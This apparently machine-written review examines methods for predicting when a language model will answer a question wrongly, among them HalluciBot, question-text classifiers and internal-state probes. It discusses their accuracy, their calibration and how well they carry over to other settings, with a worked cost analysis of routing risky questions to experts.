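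Mothe and Tanguy (2005), in *Linguistic features to predict query difficulty*, studied whether a query's wording can predict poor search results. They measured 16 linguistic features of 200 queries from four rounds of TREC, an evaluation programme for search systems, and compared them with the systems' average precision and recall. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that are returned.

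Most features, including word length, showed no consistent pattern. But in three of the four rounds, precision was lower when grammatically linked words were far apart, and recall was lower when the words had many meanings. In "Term limitations for members of the U.S. congress", linked words are next to each other. In "Use of Mutual Funds in an Individual's Retirement Strategy", they are about twice as far apart on average.

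These two results are unlikely to be luck. Sixteen features, two measures and four rounds make 128 tests, so about six should be significant by chance. But the chance that even one feature would be significant in the same direction in three of the four rounds is about 0.4%. The associations could still be weak, because with 50 queries in a round, a correlation of 0.28 is significant, and that accounts for about 8% of the variation.

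Sitbon, Grivolla and colleagues (2006), in *Vers une prédiction automatique de la difficulté d'une question en langue naturelle*, predicted question difficulty for a French question-answering system, to decide when it should start a dialogue with the user. They called a question easy if at least one of the system's answers (up to five) was right. On 407 factual questions, a classifier that used only the question correctly labelled it easy or difficult 69% of the time, against a baseline of 51.6%. With only information about the documents the system had found, accuracy was 53.8%.

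### HalluciBot

Watson and colleagues applied the idea to a language model in the earlier of their two studies. To build their predictor, HalluciBot, they had GPT-3.5-turbo answer each question and five rewordings of it. They labeled a question "yes" if any of the six answers was wrong, and "no" otherwise. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model that classifies text instead of continuing it, to predict the label from the question and a tag for its task format.

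After training, HalluciBot takes little compute to run because it needs no answer from the larger model. But the label is strict, since one wrong answer in six is enough for a "yes". A question that GPT-3.5-turbo gets right 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a 47% chance of a "yes". The label also depends on the rewordings. All six answers were right for 56.4% of questions when the researchers asked the original question six times, and for 44.3% when they used rewordings. So for roughly one question in eight, the "yes" seems to come from the rewording, perhaps because it lost part of the meaning or because the model had memorised the original.

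On 22,854 test questions, HalluciBot predicted the label correctly 69.5% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the "yes" label, was 76.0%. The paper gives no simple baseline, but based on its counts, always predicting "yes" would be right 59.3% of the time and have an F1 score of 74.4%. HalluciBot therefore beat this baseline by about 10 points in accuracy and less than 2 in F1. Before the researchers tuned its cut-off, its F1 score was 73.6%, slightly below the baseline.

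Based on its published precision and recall, HalluciBot would flag about 70% of the test questions. About 70% of those would have at least one wrong answer out of six, but so would about a third of the questions it didn't flag.

Much of what HalluciBot learned was the task format. On the validation questions, adding the format tag raised accuracy from 64.1% to 73.0%. The gain on the test questions was only 3 points, which makes sense because 94% of them are multiple choice. The test questions also come from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so the 69.5% doesn't show how HalluciBot would do on questions from other benchmarks.

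### Stable weights are not accurate predictions

In their later study, Watson and colleagues report the weights of their risk model but not how accurately it predicts the labels. The closest measure they give is calibration, or how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. They sorted questions into ten groups by their predicted chance of being Risky, then compared the average prediction in each group with the share of questions that were Risky. The average gap was about 5 to 6 percentage points, whether or not a question had a given feature.

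That is fairly good calibration, but a well-calibrated model can still be unable to tell which questions are Risky. About 31% of them are, so a model that predicted 31% for every question would be perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the Risky ones.

ROC-AUC, which Cho and colleagues used to check their answer scores, does measure this ability, and guessing gives 0.5. A predictor that uses only the task format, ranking abstractive questions highest, then multiple choice, then extractive, gets 0.69 when calculated from the published counts. A predictor that uses the wording has to beat that to be worth running, and the paper doesn't show by how much the features do.

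One way to test this is to leave out each dataset in turn, fit the model on the other twelve, and count its mistakes in predicting the labels of the one left out. Watson and colleagues refit the model this way but published only the weights. Weights can stay the same while predictions get much worse, because a new dataset may be far easier or harder for reasons that the features don't capture.

To sort questions in live use, Watson and colleagues recommend the version of the model with a constant for each dataset. This is a problem in practice because a question from a bank's customer doesn't belong to any of the 13 datasets, so the model has no constant for it.

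### Does the predictor learn the risk or the topic?

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well a predictor can do without any information about the model that will answer. They used sBERT, a model too small to hold many facts, to turn each question into a list of numbers. A classifier then used those numbers to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Across six datasets, the ROC-AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83.

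The best result, 0.83, was on the ParaRel dataset, where Llama's accuracy varies widely by topic. When Seo and colleagues regrouped the questions so that the test topics never appeared in training, the figure fell to 0.58. The predictor had mostly learned which topics Llama was bad at.

The predictor could also learn the type of question. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time, so the predictor can rate those questions as less likely to be answered wrongly. Without them, the ROC-AUC on HotpotQA fell from about 0.7 to 0.55. Reference answers can also be incomplete. One dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. A predictor trained on such labels partly learns which questions have incomplete references.

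Seo and colleagues call this benchmark hacking, but that label is too harsh for some uses. If a model really is worse at history, sending history questions to an expert is sensible even if the predictor can't distinguish between them. But a predictor that relies on topic has little basis for predicting errors when customers ask about something new.

### Looking inside the model

A predictor can also use information from the model itself. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The text-only predictor used a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. The stated-confidence method asked each model how likely it was to answer correctly, from 0 to 100%. The probe applied a simple formula to the model's internal state after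 the model had read the question and before it wrote anything.

To build the probe, they averaged the internal states for questions that the model went on to answer correctly ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and incorrectly ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). The difference between the averages, $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$, is a direction from "will be wrong" to "will be right". For a new question with internal state $h$, the score is

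$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the point halfway between the two averages. A higher score predicts a right answer.

The researchers trained the text-only predictor and the probe on TriviaQA and tested them on other datasets. The table gives the ROC-AUC, averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Question text | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
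| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Which country is a city in? | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| When was a notable person born? | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Which country won an Olympic gold medal? | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

On TriviaQA, the question's text was the best predictor. On every other dataset it did much worse, and on simple arithmetic it was worse than guessing. The performance of the probe of the model's internal state dropped less, so that state must contain information about the model's own knowledge that the text doesn't. Neither method worked on GSM8K, perhaps because mistakes in a long calculation happen along the way and can't be detected at the start.

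For most of these models, stated confidence predicted correctness poorly, but for Llama 3.3 70B it was the best predictor of correct arithmetic (0.91). *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) as finding that probes often recover better-calibrated confidence estimates.

Probes can learn topics too. In the ParaRel test, a more complex probe fell from 0.89 on familiar topics to 0.70 on new ones. Seo and colleagues got steadier results by telling Llama to answer in one word and using the probabilities it gave its most likely first words. That method scored 0.69 on the original version of ParaRel and 0.73 on new topics, higher than the probe's 0.70.

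A bank that uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't read the model's internal state, but it can ask the same question twice and withhold the answer if the two replies disagree, as Kalai and colleagues did. With Gemini 3 Pro, about two thirds of the extra refusals replaced a wrong answer, whereas 28% of its original answers were wrong. The method requires at least one more answer per question, but it needs no training data and always reflects the model in use.

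### Will a predictor work for the next model?

HalluciBot was trained on output from GPT-3.5-turbo. Watson and colleagues' later weights describe an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, or possibly GPT-3.5-turbo again, since the two sets of labels match closely. None of these studies tested whether models from late 2026 answer the same questions wrongly.

The overall failure rate has changed, since the strongest models of 2026 seldom fail on the obscure facts that Pan and colleagues collected. A predictor trained on a much weaker model's answers will therefore give the wrong probabilities, even if it ranks the questions perfectly.

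A lower failure rate also makes flags less useful. At its tuned cut-off, HalluciBot catches about 83% of the "yes" questions and wrongly flags about half of the others. If these rates stayed the same for a newer model with a "yes" rate of 5% instead of 59%, about 92% of the flags would be false alarms.

Wrong probabilities are fairly easy to fix if the predictor still ranks questions correctly by risk. For example, if the new model's odds of failing are a tenth of the old model's on every question, a predicted risk of 50% becomes 9%. A few hundred newly graded answers would be enough to estimate that shift. A change in the ranking is more serious, because the predictor must relearn which questions are risky.

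Evidence is mixed on whether a predictor's ranking of questions by risk of error will hold for a new model. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro still recalls obscure facts less reliably than well-known ones, so a predictor that detects obscurity should remain somewhat useful. But in the test with nonexistent software packages, differences between prompts explained only about a third of the variation in hallucinations, so a new model may well fail on different questions.

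Retraining may be the simplest solution. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that 160 questions were enough to train a reasonably good probe, and that 2,560 worked as well as nearly 50,000. A predictor that learns from the text alone may need far more questions.

### What does each use require?

| Use | What the predictor must get right | What else needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An expert checks the 100 riskiest questions each day | The order of the questions | The expert makes fewer mistakes than the model |
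| An expert checks every question above a set risk | The order and the probabilities | The expert makes fewer mistakes than the model |
| The system searches for documents | Which questions a search would help | The documents improve the answers |
| The system asks the user for a missing detail | Which detail is missing | The detail improves the answer |
| Users get advice on how to write questions | Nothing | The advised change prevents errors |
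| A program rewrites questions | Nothing, unless it rewrites only risky ones | The rewrites prevent errors and keep the meaning |

The first four uses can work even if the features in the question have no effect on the answer.

For a set risk level, the probabilities matter a great deal. Let $p$ be the model's chance of a wrong answer, $h$ the expert's, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of the expert's time. Sending the question to the expert pays if

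$$(p-h)L > c.$$

If a wrong answer costs \$200, the expert's time costs \$10 and the expert is wrong 2% of the time, sending a question to the expert saves money on average whenever $p$, the probability that the model's answer is wrong, is above 7%. A typical calibration error of 5 or 6 percentage points, as in Watson and colleagues' model, is nearly as large as that threshold. A bank whose expert has time for only 100 questions a day doesn't have this problem, because it can send the 100 questions with the highest predicted $p$.

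Searching for documents is a harder case, because the riskiest questions aren't always the ones that a search helps most. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that retrieval can add uncertainty as well as remove it, since the documents may be irrelevant, incomplete or contradictory. In Su and Cardie's tests, the models were less accurate on ambiguous questions, but retrieved passages also helped less on those questions. A system that searched only when a question was ambiguous would have missed the questions where searching helped more.

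It would be better to predict the benefit directly. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a method by Jeong and colleagues (2024) that does something similar, training a classifier on which strategy succeeded on each question rather than on whether the model's own answer was right.

Some rules that use only the question to decide when a model should search mostly separate one dataset from another. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025) tested several such rules with Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets. A rule based on the question's complexity triggered a search for only 10% of TriviaQA questions, but for 94% to 100% of the questions in each of the other five datasets. That may avoid many searches on trivia, but it hardly distinguishes between questions within the other datasets. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared 35 methods and found that established measures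 of the model's uncertainty were often more useful than newer, more complicated systems.

HalluciBot's results for routing look much better. Changing the format tag from abstractive to extractive made it reclassify 60% of 948 flagged questions as safe, while rewriting the questions did so for only 9.7%. But both figures come from HalluciBot's predictions, not from grading new answers. The extractive tag also means that the question comes with a passage someone chose for it, and a real search doesn't always find a suitable passage.

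### When the predictor marks its own work

Advice on wording and automatic rewriting both depend on how changing a question affects the answers, which a risk score can't show. Watson and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite flagged questions, in some cases with HalluciBot's score as guidance, and then ran HalluciBot on the new versions. The new scores are also predictions, so they don't show whether the rewritten questions got fewer wrong answers.

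| Method | Reclassified as safe | Right at least once in five tries (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rewrite | 14.8% | 92.9% |
| Rewrite guided by the risk score | 30.2% | 94.3% |
| The same, with predicted agreement between answers | 31.9% | 90.2% |
| Best-scoring of several rewrites | 50.6% | 95.2% |
| The same, with predicted agreement between answers | 51.4% | 95.7% |

The middle column more than triples from top to bottom, while the right-hand column rises by less than 3 points. In the third row, predicted risk improved but accuracy got worse, although answers to abstractive questions did become more similar to the reference answers. Choosing the rewrite with the best score is bound to improve the score, even if the rewrite only removes words that HalluciBot associates with wrong answers.

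The paper's abstract also reports the 95.7% as "output accuracy", but a question counts as correct if any attempt was right. Random guessing among four options would score 76% by that standard. The comparison also omits the most useful alternative, asking the original question five times.

The same problem would arise with a tool that used Watson and colleagues' later weights. It could add a date to every vague question, which would remove the tag for lack of specificity and lower the predicted risk even if the date was wrong. A bank could test whether its tool helps by rewriting a random half of the flagged questions and having people check the answers to both halves against what the customers originally asked.
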